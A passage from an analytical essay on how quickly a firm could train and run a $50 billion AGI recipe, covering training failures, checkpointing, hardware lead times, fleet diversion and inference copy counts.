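| Grok 4's compute | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 trillion | 41 trillion | 410,000 | 25 seconds |
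| $50 billion recipe | 2 × 10²⁸ | 13 trillion | 260 trillion | 2.6 million | 3.9 seconds |
| 100 times Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁸ | 20 trillion | 410 trillion | 4.1 million | 2.5 seconds |
| 1,000 times Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁹ | 65 trillion | 1,300 trillion | 13 million | 0.8 seconds |

In Meta's test on 98,000 chips, a step took about 20 seconds for a model with several trillion parameters. The $50 billion recipe would need steps about five times faster for a larger model. That is still far slower than the limit set by message delays, which is about four milliseconds per step using Epoch AI's figures of 120 layers, four exchanges per layer and nine microseconds per exchange. The difficulty is moving enough data, which better networks and larger batches would make easier.

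The critical batch size probably grows with the amount of training data. *Power Lines* (2025) quotes a finding that it rises roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. If so, the critical batch size would be over 100 million tokens for the $50 billion recipe, and Epoch AI calculates that efficiency wouldn't start to fall until around 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Even a run 1,000 times Grok 4's size would then be efficient. But the finding comes from a model with 302 million parameters, and the recipe's model would have about 40,000 times as many.

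Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, provide some support for extrapolating. They measured the critical batch size directly and found that it grew similarly during training in models with one billion and seven billion parameters. By starting with small batches and enlarging them, they trained the smaller model to a slightly lower error in 43% fewer steps.

### How often the cluster stops

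In most large runs, every chip has to finish a step before any can start the next, so one broken chip stops the whole job. Meta recorded 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. The unexpected ones happened about once every three hours, or once per 50,000 chip-hours.

If each chip fails once in N years, a cluster of g chips stops every N/g years on average. Llama 3's rate corresponds to N = 5.7. To avoid starting again after each failure, engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of everything needed to resume training. Frequent checkpoints take up time, while infrequent ones mean repeating more work. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* derives the best interval between them:

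t = √(2c / gλ)

Here c is the time it takes to save a checkpoint and λ is each chip's failure rate. The table uses Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5 seconds for c. The last column gives the additional loss if every restart takes ten minutes.

| Chips | Time between failures | Best checkpoint interval | Time lost to saving and repeating work | Time lost to restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 hours | 16 minutes | 0.5% | 0.3% |
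| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 95 seconds | 5% | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 30 seconds | 17% | All of it |

Without checkpoints, even the 1,000-chip cluster would almost never complete a four-month run. With checkpoints, each failure on that cluster delays the run by about eight minutes of repeated work plus the restart time. Checkpoints would also save most of the work on a million-chip cluster, but the next failure would come before the cluster had restarted.

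Salpekar and colleagues found that restarts take up to ten minutes at around 100,000 chips. Reconnecting the chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The researchers expect a failure every 18 minutes, which would leave only 44% of the time for training. This may be too pessimistic, because their 32,000-chip job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, a 100,000-chip job would have a failure about every 50 minutes if each server holds eight chips, leaving about 80% of the time for training.

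Their solution is to divide the cluster into 12 groups, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, and the others soon resume training. In a test on 98,000 chips, this reduced the time when all training stops after a failure from ten minutes to three, which they estimate raises useful time from 44% to 80%. They expect two fixes to halve this stall to about 90 seconds. But at Llama 3's failure rate, the $50 billion cluster would have a failure every 90 seconds, so it would still have no time for training.

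Epoch AI is more optimistic, concluding that hardware failures won't limit the size of training runs. It proposes keeping copies of each chip's state in other chips' memory, which would cut the time to save a checkpoint to about a third of a second. It also proposes having spare servers ready, and 480 would be enough for a million chips. Epoch AI is probably right that failures impose no fundamental limit, but its calculation mostly counts the time spent saving and repeating work. Engineers would still have to make restarts many times faster than Meta's.

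A firm with new chips and an inexperienced team should expect more failures than the table shows. When Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 chips, it had over 40 interruptions in two weeks, or about one every eight hours rather than every 50, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an estimate that dealing with failures took 56% of the training time. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) notes that a brand-new cluster is more likely to have faulty chips. Removing the worst machines helps a lot. In a 63-server cluster that Lablup studied in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), three servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a machine.

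Experienced operators do much better. Meta's useful time was over 90% with Llama 3 and 95–97% with the later 32,000-chip job. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance reached 97% over three months on 9,600 chips, despite detecting more than 38,000 explicit failures.

A damaged chip can return wrong numbers without stopping the job or giving any warning. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained Gemini, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical faults to just seven servers, but each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. That job used about 32,000 chips. The $50 billion cluster has about 60 times as many, so such faults would be far more common, and a team that took days to investigate each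 one would fall behind.

### Instability and settings that change with size

Training can also go wrong when all the hardware works. The model's error may suddenly jump, which researchers call a loss spike. Sometimes the model recovers by itself, and sometimes the engineers have to return to an earlier checkpoint and change something. Tests on small models can miss this problem. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports no spikes in chemistry models with fewer than ten layers, and more spikes as layers were added.

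A short test can also miss instability that appears only late in a run. *K2-V2* (2025) reports a severe spike around step 464,000 of its run. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports that one change to the architecture can prevent early spikes, but that a slower instability can still develop late in a long run.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes notable instability in training models of around a trillion parameters. Returning to earlier checkpoints stopped the loss spikes only temporarily. The engineers remedied the problem by limiting extreme values inside the network and using slightly older parameters to decide which sub-networks should process each token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports no instability in a later run on 45 trillion tokens, though the Flash models are the smaller ones in DeepSeek's range. Meta also saw few spikes with Llama 3 and never had to intervene to stop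 the training from diverging. Large runs can therefore become unstable, but not all do, and teams have usually found a remedy during the run.

The recipe's settings may also need to change with size. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, found in small tests that the best learning rate falls with the square root of the number of parameters. A run with 100 times the compute needs a model ten times larger, so by that rule its learning rate should be about a third as high. With 1,000 times the compute, it should be less than a fifth as high.

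Such rules spare developers from testing settings at full size, but the evidence for them can be weak. The *K2-Horizon* developers planned a batch of 67 million tokens for their 375-billion-parameter model, then tested scaled-down batches on three small models. Halving the batch reduced the error on training data by 3–5%. On data the models hadn't seen, it reduced the error by 1.1% and 0.4% in two models and raised it by 0.1% in the third. They halved the batch for the large model anyway, which was reasonable because they couldn't afford to train it twice.

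### Data and training tasks

The recipe specifies what kind of data the model needs, but developers still have to find enough of it. Under the assumptions in the table of steps, the $50 billion run would use 260 trillion tokens, almost six times what DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used. A run with 1,000 times Grok 4's compute would use 1,300 trillion. Developers could repeat data, generate it with other models, or add images and video. *Report on frontier model training* says that data probably won't run out, but that it's uncertain whether any of the available solutions would let runs keep growing as fast as they have.

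Reinforcement learning needs tasks with reliable scoring instead of more text. Developers can generate mathematics problems in bulk, but it is harder to produce thousands of realistic projects that test whether a system can manage a factory or plan a year of research. If the recipe requires the system to learn from the results of month-long projects, developers can use extra chips to run more projects at once, but each project still takes a month.

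### Whether to do an intermediate run first

Stein-Perlman argues that a 10²⁸ FLOP run would go better if the laboratory had done a 10²⁷ FLOP run a year earlier, though he doesn't know how much better. Experience with large runs supports him. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) compares two runs about a month apart. After the first, the engineers improved their software and saved checkpoints more often, and the second lost much less work. At Meta, faulty processors fell from first to fourth among the causes of interruptions after engineers dealt with particular kinds of failure.

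Engineers discover some problems only at full size. In Meta's 98,000-chip test, each failure stalled the cluster longer than they expected, partly because of two problems that aren't hard to fix but that nobody had noticed in smaller tests. A system that prevents sudden changes in power use added 45 seconds when all the chips stopped together, and a software bug added another 45.

The alternative is to predict the large run from small ones. Scaling laws do this for the error in predicting text, but a small mistake in the exponent matters a lot over a thousandfold increase in compute. Suppose the firm estimates that the exponent b in the formula given earlier is 0.05. It would then expect 1,000 times the compute to leave 71% of the removable error. If b is actually 0.04, 76% would remain, and the firm would need more than five times as much compute to reach 71%. An intermediate run ten times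 larger than the small ones could reveal the mistake, because it would leave 91% of the removable error instead of the expected 89%, and developers can usually measure error precisely enough to detect that difference.

Even if the firm accurately predicted the model's error, the model could still disappoint, as GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 did. The firm could train an intermediate version of the AGI and test its abilities directly before paying for the full run. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one technical reason to scale up in stages like this, which is that it helps to know how well an algorithm scales before launching a much larger run.

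Engineers can also test part of a large run without the chips. Meta's team simulated a 100,000-chip job on ordinary processors and found that determining which groups were healthy would take nine seconds. They cut this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready, and the cluster later matched the simulation. But this kind of simulation skips the training arithmetic, so it can't reveal loss spikes.

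Once the firm has the chips, an intermediate run with a tenth of the compute would take only 12 days on the full cluster. However, the smaller model would need steps three times as fast, so using a third of the chips for about five weeks would be more efficient. The other chips could be used meanwhile to serve customers or test the restart software. Skipping the intermediate run would save those five weeks but put a four-month run at risk, so even a firm in a race should probably do the intermediate run.

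### A recipe that needs different hardware

The chips might also be the wrong kind, a possibility Branwen considers in *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*. Current data centres suit training that many chips, perhaps up to a million, can do in parallel. If the best method turned out to be a search through many possible answers, the chips would still be useful, because search also divides well. But a new method might need millions or billions of small steps, each depending on the one before. It could be an optimizer that is hard to divide among chips, or a method that carefully chooses every example before training on it.

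Branwen suggests that such a method might use only a few dozen to a hundred chips, and that adding more would slow it down. The rest of the data centre could run older models but could not help train the new one. The builder would want a single, extremely fast chip, such as the dinner-plate-sized ones Cerebras makes. If that chip were 50 times faster per step than the best ordinary one, a training run that took the builder six months would take competitors 25 years.

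He gives this less than a 25% chance, but thinks a firm spending $100 billion should put at least $100 million into insurance, for example by buying options on Cerebras hardware. This precaution is cheap but covers only one kind of mismatch.

A serial method hardly fits the original argument, because it wouldn't need $50 billion of chips. It would mainly need time, and buying more chips wouldn't shorten that. A method that can use two million chips must be highly parallel, or most of them would be idle. A firm that buys its chips before the method is known may find its hardware advantage of little use if the method turns out to be serial.

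### Weeks, months and years

A firm that has already trained on 100,000 chips should be able to solve most of these problems in weeks. It knows how to split a model, its software already handles most failures, and it can adjust settings using small tests. A loss spike may delay the run by a few days, or by a few weeks if the first remedies don't work. A firm without that experience might need a year or more to learn the same things, unless it hires people who have done it before.

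Extending the system from 100,000 chips to two million is likely to take months. The engineers must make restarts much faster, and they can confirm that these work only by testing them on a large part of the cluster. They can do much of the design while the firm waits for its chips. Producing enough good training tasks could also take months, or longer if the recipe depends on feedback from slow projects in the real world. Only a few obstacles would take years to overcome, including a method that needs a new kind of chip, or a run so large that it can't be efficient without a better network or a new way to use larger batches.

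AI systems that write and debug software should shorten the first two kinds of work. Much of this work consists of reading logs, finding faults and rewriting communication code, and conventional software already does part of it. During the 54 days of Llama 3 training, significant human intervention was needed only three times. Meta's newer diagnostic tool identified the faulty server in 97.8% of about 1,500 deliberately induced failures. AI could plausibly reduce several months of preparation to several weeks, but the main run would still take four months. An instability that appears in the third month of the run would still take three months to find.

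## How fast money becomes chips, buildings and power

A firm that has $50 billion but not the two million chips can get them in four ways. It can divert chips it already owns from other work, or rent them from another firm. It can buy new chips and install them in a building with enough power. If chips, buildings or power are unavailable, it can pay for new factories, data centres or power plants. Diverting and renting can take only days or weeks, because the chips are already running. Buying usually takes months and building takes years, and paying more only partly shortens the wait.

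Real clusters contain many types of chip, so we compare them with the $50 billion cluster in H100 equivalents, the unit used in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A cluster's H100 equivalents are the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at peak. In training it might reach 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, which is roughly the percentage Meta achieved with Llama 3. The $50 billion cluster does 2 × 10²¹ useful FLOP per second, so it is as fast as five million H100s. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), suppliers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, so the firm would need a quarter of that amount for one training run.

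The cluster would also need a lot of power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projects that OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, will have a million H100 equivalents and draw 1.2 gigawatts (GW) when complete. At the same efficiency, five million H100 equivalents would need 6 GW, more than half of New York City's peak demand. With the more efficient chips likely at sites that open in 2028, the cluster would need about 2.4 GW.

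### Epoch AI's lead times

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lead time for each way of getting hardware, from planning a project to using the result:

| What the firm has to do | Spending on compute | Lead time | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About none | Cloud companies rent out up to a few thousand chips at short notice |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year | Meta took six months to add 10,000 chips to a cluster |
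| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years | Typical for hundreds of thousands of chips |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | The largest US power plants have taken 2–6 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years | Equipment takes 12–18 months to arrive, then needs installing and adjusting |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years | About three years of construction, plus permits |

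These waits overlap because a firm can order chips while builders are still laying foundations. The total time therefore depends mostly on the longest wait. For large sites and power plants, Epoch AI chose figures near the low end of past waits because it reasoned that builders can work on several buildings at once and that demand from AI firms may remove some of the usual obstacles.

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. A straight line through the midpoints of the table rises at almost exactly that rate. On that line, a $50 billion cluster takes about three years, a $100 billion cluster 3.3 years and a $1 trillion cluster 4.3 years.

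The effect on long-run growth could be larger, because Epoch AI expects investors to wait for the returns from one round of hardware before they pay for a much bigger one. OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI moves the date to around 2035 after allowing for longer lead times.

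A simple model gives similar dates. Suppose the lead time is one year today and rises by k years with each tenfold increase, and that growth slows in proportion, so that a lead time twice as long halves the growth rate. The time needed for n tenfold increases is then:

time = 2.9 × (n + k × n² / 2) years

In the formula, 2.9 years is the time a tenfold increase takes when growth is 2.2-fold a year. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases. The term containing k is the delay.

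Epoch AI is inconsistent about k, the amount by which lead times rise for each tenfold increase. Its best guess is a year, but it later writes that the rise might be only four months instead of eight. The table shows what each figure implies for the trillion-dollar cluster and for a single $50 billion project. The last column extrapolates from a lead time of 18 months for a $3 billion data centre.

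| Added lead time for each tenfold increase | Delay to the trillion-dollar cluster | Approximate date | Lead time for $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.6 years | 2032 | 1.9 years |
| 8 months | 3.2 years | 2033–34 | 2.3 years |
| 1 year | 4.9 years | 2035 | 2.7 years |

The choice matters a lot for a forecast of the 2030s but much less for the $50 billion recipe. Even at four months per step, a firm that has to build its cluster waits almost two years, then another four months for the training run.

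### How quickly firms have built data centres

xAI's first Colossus data centre is a striking exception to Epoch AI's estimates. xAI completed it, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, when a project of that size typically takes one to two years. Larger sites have taken longer. The next table combines construction dates from the Stargate report, computing capacity from Epoch AI's record of the largest data centres, and power from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The power figures for November cover only the computing hardware, not cooling.

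| Site | Start of work, or first record | First chips running (H100 equivalents) | Latest state or projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2025 | October 2025 (280,000) | 946 megawatts (MW) in November 2026 |
| Abilene, Texas (OpenAI and Oracle) | Second quarter of 2024 | September 2025 (130,000) | 824 MW in November 2026 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | December 2024 | None expected before December 2026 | 3.7 million H100 equivalents projected for January 2028 |
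| Shackelford County, Texas (OpenAI and Oracle) | Third quarter of 2025 | Projected for January 2027 (310,000) | Completion projected for late 2028 |

Colossus 2 reached nearly a gigawatt in about 20 months, somewhat faster than the two to three years Epoch AI gives for a very large site. Its capacity may have been even higher, since another page of Epoch AI's data lists 1,246 MW. Epoch AI estimates both capacities from satellite images, permits and company statements, and thinks about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

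Abilene fits the expected two to three years. Its 824 MW comes to about 1.15 GW after Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling, so the site is almost complete after two and a half years. Sources have disagreed about its progress. *Where are all the data centers*, from Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, reported that only two buildings were running nearly two years into the project, at about 103 MW each. Epoch AI's Stargate report counted four in April 2026. But Epoch AI's record of computing capacity shows only a quarter of the planned one million H100 equivalents in late March, which is what two of the eight buildings would provide. The newsletter was therefore probably right about the site that winter, though the site has since caught up.

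Epoch AI first expected Hyperion to take four to five years and finish in late 2029 or 2030, but it now projects 2028. If Meta meets that date, the project will have taken a little over three years. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years for sites of around a gigawatt. So Epoch AI's estimates for individual sites have held up fairly well, though its first estimate for Hyperion was too pessimistic.

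Its forecast that growth would slow from 2.2-fold a year has been less accurate so far. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI's data-centre power tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) reports that the combined capacity of 93 very large AI sites tracked by the International Energy Agency grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years.

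Growth has kept its pace because firms have ordered more without waiting for results. OpenAI and its partners started work on six more US sites between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, while Abilene was less than half complete. Together the seven sites should have about 20 million H100 equivalents by 2029, as many as the whole world had at the end of 2025. A long lead time delays each data centre, but it doesn't reduce the growth rate if the next one is already under construction. The forecast slowdown could still come later. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI's internal plans might mean about 12 GW by the end of 2027, or growth of 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold.

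A firm could use capacity it had already ordered for the $50 billion recipe, as Anthropic could. It would wait the full two or three years only for hardware beyond its existing plans.

### Shortages in 2026

An urgent buyer in 2026 would compete for parts that are already scarce. The world added about 13 million H100 equivalents in 2025, so the $50 billion cluster would have taken four and a half months of that year's output. If the stock triples again in 2026, as Epoch AI's forecast roughly implies, the cluster would take six or seven weeks of output. But other customers have already ordered most of those chips. Chip rents, whose rise Newman took as a sign of shortage, went up by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

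Making more chips takes years. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. On its October 2026 earnings call, it described almost 25 construction projects worldwide, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*. TSMC plans to start production at its second Arizona factory in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than it had intended. It also announced another factory in Tainan, Taiwan, which should start production in the first half of 2028, so a firm that ordered chips today would get none from that factory until then. If work on the Tainan factory began around the announcement, it will take less than two years, compared with the four to five that Epoch AI allows for a new factory, but TSMC is adding it to a site where it was already expanding.

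Each AI chip also needs advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS, which joins the processor and its memory into one unit. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that demand for CoWoS remains strong and that TSMC is working with customers to provide enough. TSMC is spending $60–64 billion on new capacity in 2026 and expects to spend more over the next two years. A customer that offers extra money might therefore find it easier to move up the queue than to get TSMC to produce more.

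Memory may be even scarcer. Newman's *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* cites an analyst's forecast that AI will use more than half of the world's DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, in 2026 and 69% in 2027. Laptop and phone makers have already raised prices. Until recently AI firms could get more memory by outbidding the makers of other devices, but once AI uses two thirds of the supply, much less is left to buy. The insurance broker Howden expects the hardware shortages to ease in late 2027 or early 2028, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*.

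Howden is more worried about electricity. Data centres' demand for power has risen by 19% a year since 2000, while the US grid has expanded by 2% a year. Connecting a large data centre to the grid took 12–18 months in 2022 and now takes four years or more, according to Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center*. Most manufacturers need two to four years to supply a large transformer. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that US AI data centres will need 20–30 GW by late 2027. Even 30 GW is only about 5% of the country's generating capacity, so the difficulty is getting that much power to particular places soon.

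Firms can avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own power. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will burn gas in their own plants, which costs more but probably saves time. Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on gas turbines for the same reason. But turbines have become scarce, partly because manufacturers can't make enough blades, so each firm that buys them lengthens the wait for the next.

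Local opposition causes further delays. Mint's *Musk warns delay in data center buildout could leave AI companies short* (2026) cites a count of moratorium actions against 400 data centres since January 2026, compared with 45 in the previous three years. Projects under construction are fairly safe, but those due from 2028 onwards are at greater risk. Morgan Stanley estimates that 35–50% of planned AI capacity faces delays or opposition, and blames the grid, equipment, labour and local politics more than a lack of capital. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) had given a similar upper figure for capacity due that year. Elon Musk said in November that getting that much compute "turned on, cooled and working reliably is incredibly hard".

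Power and buildings would probably take longer to get than chips for a firm starting from nothing in late 2026. It could hope to have a $50 billion cluster in 2028 or 2029. A firm with money and a complete recipe but no hardware would have to wait at least as long as the time between GPT-3 and PaLM.

### Turning existing fleets over to the recipe

Large technology firms can start by diverting chips they already own. Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million and Amazon about 2.5 million.

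A firm would need about 125,000 H100 equivalents to repeat Grok 4's training run, the largest known, in just under four months. The table compares that number with several fleets and shows how long each fleet would need for the $50 billion recipe. The figures for the laboratories cover the chips they use, most of which they rent or share with a parent company.

| Fleet at the end of 2025 | H100 equivalents | Multiple of a Grok 4 run | Time for the $50 billion run |
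|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all uses | 5 million | 40 | 4 months |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 28 | 5 months |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 20 | 8 months |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 14 | 11 months |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 13 | 12 months |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 10 | 16 months |

If all those chips had been installed, Google could therefore have trained the AGI in four months without buying anything. About a fifth were probably still waiting to be installed, so training would have taken somewhat longer. If Google's fleet tripled in 2026, as the world's did in 2025, Google could now do the run in four months with a third of its chips.

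Epoch AI divides the work these fleets do into three kinds. Cloud businesses rent some of the chips to customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Internal laboratories use others to train and run their own models. The rest support products such as search and advertising, where Google and Meta use large AI systems to choose what people see. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind probably uses slightly less than half.

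We can estimate the lost revenue from the rents that AI laboratories pay. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its capacity rose from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million H100 equivalents. If it averaged a million H100 equivalents, each cost $16,000 a year. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. That is at most $50,000 a year for each H100 equivalent, probably including a premium for immediate access. At these rates, renting out five million H100 equivalents would bring in $25 billion to $80 billion during the training run.

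So diversion could cost as much as buying the chips, or more. Cloud customers who lost service for four months might never return, and some would have contracts that entitle them to compensation. Advertising systems may also earn much more than the rent on the chips they use. In exchange, the firm starts two or three years earlier.

It could lose less revenue by choosing what to stop. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and serving customers. A laboratory that suspended its other research would lose little revenue at first, although it would fall behind if the recipe failed. If Google DeepMind has a similar split, its research chips alone would need about two years for the $50 billion run. Adding the chips that run its models for the public would cut this to a year, and also taking half of Google's cloud capacity would cut it to around seven months.

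Renting is a less promising way to get so many chips. Ordinary cloud contracts cover at most a few thousand chips, and the $50 billion cluster would have been roughly a third of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. A rich customer can sometimes rent an entire data centre, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, but that deal was possible because xAI had more hardware than it could use. The $50 billion run would need about 17 data centres of that size.

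### Training one model at many sites

No single site could have done the run quickly in 2026. The largest at the end of May was Meta's Prometheus, which had about 760,000 H100 equivalents and would need two years to do the run. Hyperion, at its projected size in 2028, would need about five months. Google has the largest fleet but spreads it across many sites. Epoch AI recorded 13 of them as running by the end of May 2026. Together they had about 1.6 million H100 equivalents, but the largest had only 310,000.

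Whether distant sites can train one model together depends mainly on how much data they have to exchange. With data parallelism, each site holds a full copy of the recipe's 13-trillion-parameter model, and the sites combine their gradients at every step. At two bytes per parameter, one set of gradients is 26 terabytes, or 208 terabits. The run needs a step every 3.9 seconds, so each site would have to send and receive at least 53 terabits per second, and about twice that with the usual ways of combining gradients.

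That is a lot of traffic, but it is physically possible. A single pair of optical fibres can carry a few tens of terabits per second, so each site would need several pairs for this alone. Distance is a smaller problem, because a signal crosses 1,000 kilometres of fibre in about five milliseconds and each step takes 3.9 seconds. A firm with spare fibre between its sites might need only new equipment at each end, but otherwise it would need another construction project to lay the fibre. The sites could instead train separately for many steps and then average their parameters. Doing this once every 100 steps would cut the traffic a hundredfold, though the model might learn less from the same amount of computation.

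Mixed hardware would be another nuisance. Almost four fifths of Google's capacity is its own chips, called TPUs, and the rest is mostly Nvidia's. A recipe tested only on Nvidia chips would need new software before it could use most of Google's fleet. Sites with slower chips would also need smaller shares of each batch, or faster sites would spend much of their time waiting.

Reinforcement learning is much easier to spread out. Most of the computation goes into generating attempts at problems, the same kind of work chips do when they serve customers. A distant site occasionally needs a fresh copy of the parameters, and it sends back only text and scores. Copying 26 terabytes over a link of one terabit per second takes about three and a half minutes. If most of the recipe's compute goes into reinforcement learning, a firm could keep the central training at one or two large sites and use scattered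 inference chips for the rest. Diversion would be slower if the recipe were mainly pre-training, because engineers would first have to connect the sites and test the connections.

Diverting existing hardware also favours firms that own it. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and can redirect only what they have rented. To get more, they would have to convince a cloud company to turn away other customers, and that company might prefer to build the AGI itself. Google has both a leading laboratory and the most hardware, so it could act without anyone else's agreement.

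## Whether an expensive AGI would be worth running

Google could train the AGI on its own chips, but it would give up at least $25 billion in rent during the run. Google would recover that money only if the finished AGI did work worth more than the hardware it occupied. The fifth premise therefore depends mainly on how much hardware each copy needs.

### How many copies the training cluster could run

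Once training ends, the same chips can run the finished model. The rules of thumb for language models give the number of copies:

1. Training takes 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If it lasts T seconds, the cluster does 6ND / T FLOP per second.
2. A copy that produces r tokens a second needs 2Nr FLOP per second.
3. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the number of copies, 3D / (Tr).

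N cancels out because a larger model needs a proportionally larger cluster to train in the same time. The formula gives 45 × 10¹² / (8.64 × 10⁶ × 10), or about 520,000 copies, for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, with each copy producing ten tokens a second.

Ten tokens a second is a high standard for one worker. *Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post that compares several such estimates, puts average typing speed at 52 words a minute and reading speed at 238, or about five tokens a second. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner assumes that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, so the 520,000 copies would be equivalent to three million people. Davidson used ten tokens a second and estimated that OpenAI could run 300,000 copies of GPT-4 on the chips that trained it. He expected each later generation to use ten times as much data, which would allow ten times as many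 copies.

We can price a copy by the rent that its chips would otherwise earn. OpenAI paid $16,000 a year for each H100 equivalent. One of the $25,000 chips is as fast as 2.5 H100s, so at that rate it costs about $4.60 an hour. If the model trained on 15 trillion tokens has 750 billion parameters, one chip runs 67 copies, and each copy costs 7 cents an hour.

The $50 billion recipe uses 13 trillion parameters and 260 trillion training tokens. Its cluster could run 7.8 million copies at about $1.20 an hour each. A professional who costs an employer $100 an hour is more than 80 times as expensive, so an AGI of this kind would easily be worth running.

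### Where the formula is too generous

The formula counts only the tokens a copy produces, but most of the tokens a working agent handles are input. In the coding tasks that *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) examines, output made up only about 3% of the tokens. Over 90% were input the model had already processed, for which the provider had stored the intermediate results. Such input is cheap, but at one developer's list prices, input as a whole still accounted for about half the bill. A more realistic cost for the recipe's AGI is therefore around $2.40 an hour.

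Those stored results also take up memory. All the copies on a group of chips share one set of parameters, but each needs its own record of the text it is working on. At one byte per parameter, the recipe's model occupies 13 terabytes. If each copy's record is 1% of the model's size and each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, the cluster can hold at most three million copies. If each record is 10%, the limit is about 300,000.

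Chips also tend to be less efficient at generating text than at training models. A model can process a whole training document at once, but it must generate text one token at a time. Providers compensate by running many copies together, which makes each copy slower. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* describes this trade-off between speed and cost, and finds that communication delays between chips are a critical limit on fast generation. An AGI that thinks ten times as fast as a person may therefore cost more than ten times as much per hour as one that thinks at human speed.

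The formula can overstate the number of copies threefold if the training is mostly reinforcement learning, because generating attempts at problems takes 2N FLOP per token instead of 6N. A cluster that spent nearly all its training time generating attempts could run only D / (Tr) copies afterwards, the same number it ran during training.

Long reasoning can make a much larger difference. *Counting AGIs* proposes a factor for "capabilities per token", which is 0.001 if a model needs 1,000 tokens where a person would need one. (The printed formula divides by this factor, which would increase the number of copies, but the paper's explanation shows that the factor should reduce it.) With a factor of 0.001, the recipe's 7.8 million copies become 7,800, and each costs about $1,200 an hour. If the AGI instead needs ten times as many tokens as a person, reading doubles the bill and generation is half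 as efficient as training, the cluster could run about 195,000 copies at $48 an hour each, which is still cheaper than the professional. If it needs 100 times as many tokens as a person, each copy would cost $480 an hour.

### What a million copies could do

devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, argued that a developer that trains an AGI by current methods will immediately be able to run about a million copies. The post starts from the 24,000 H100s that Meta used for its Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. Each chip can produce about 2,000 tokens a second with that model, so at 40 tokens a second for each copy, the cluster could run 1.2 million.

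This example pairs a fairly small model with a cluster that Meta was also using to train a much larger one. A model with 400 billion parameters needs almost six times as much computation for each token. The same chips would still run about 200,000 copies of it, or 800,000 if each copy produced ten tokens a second.

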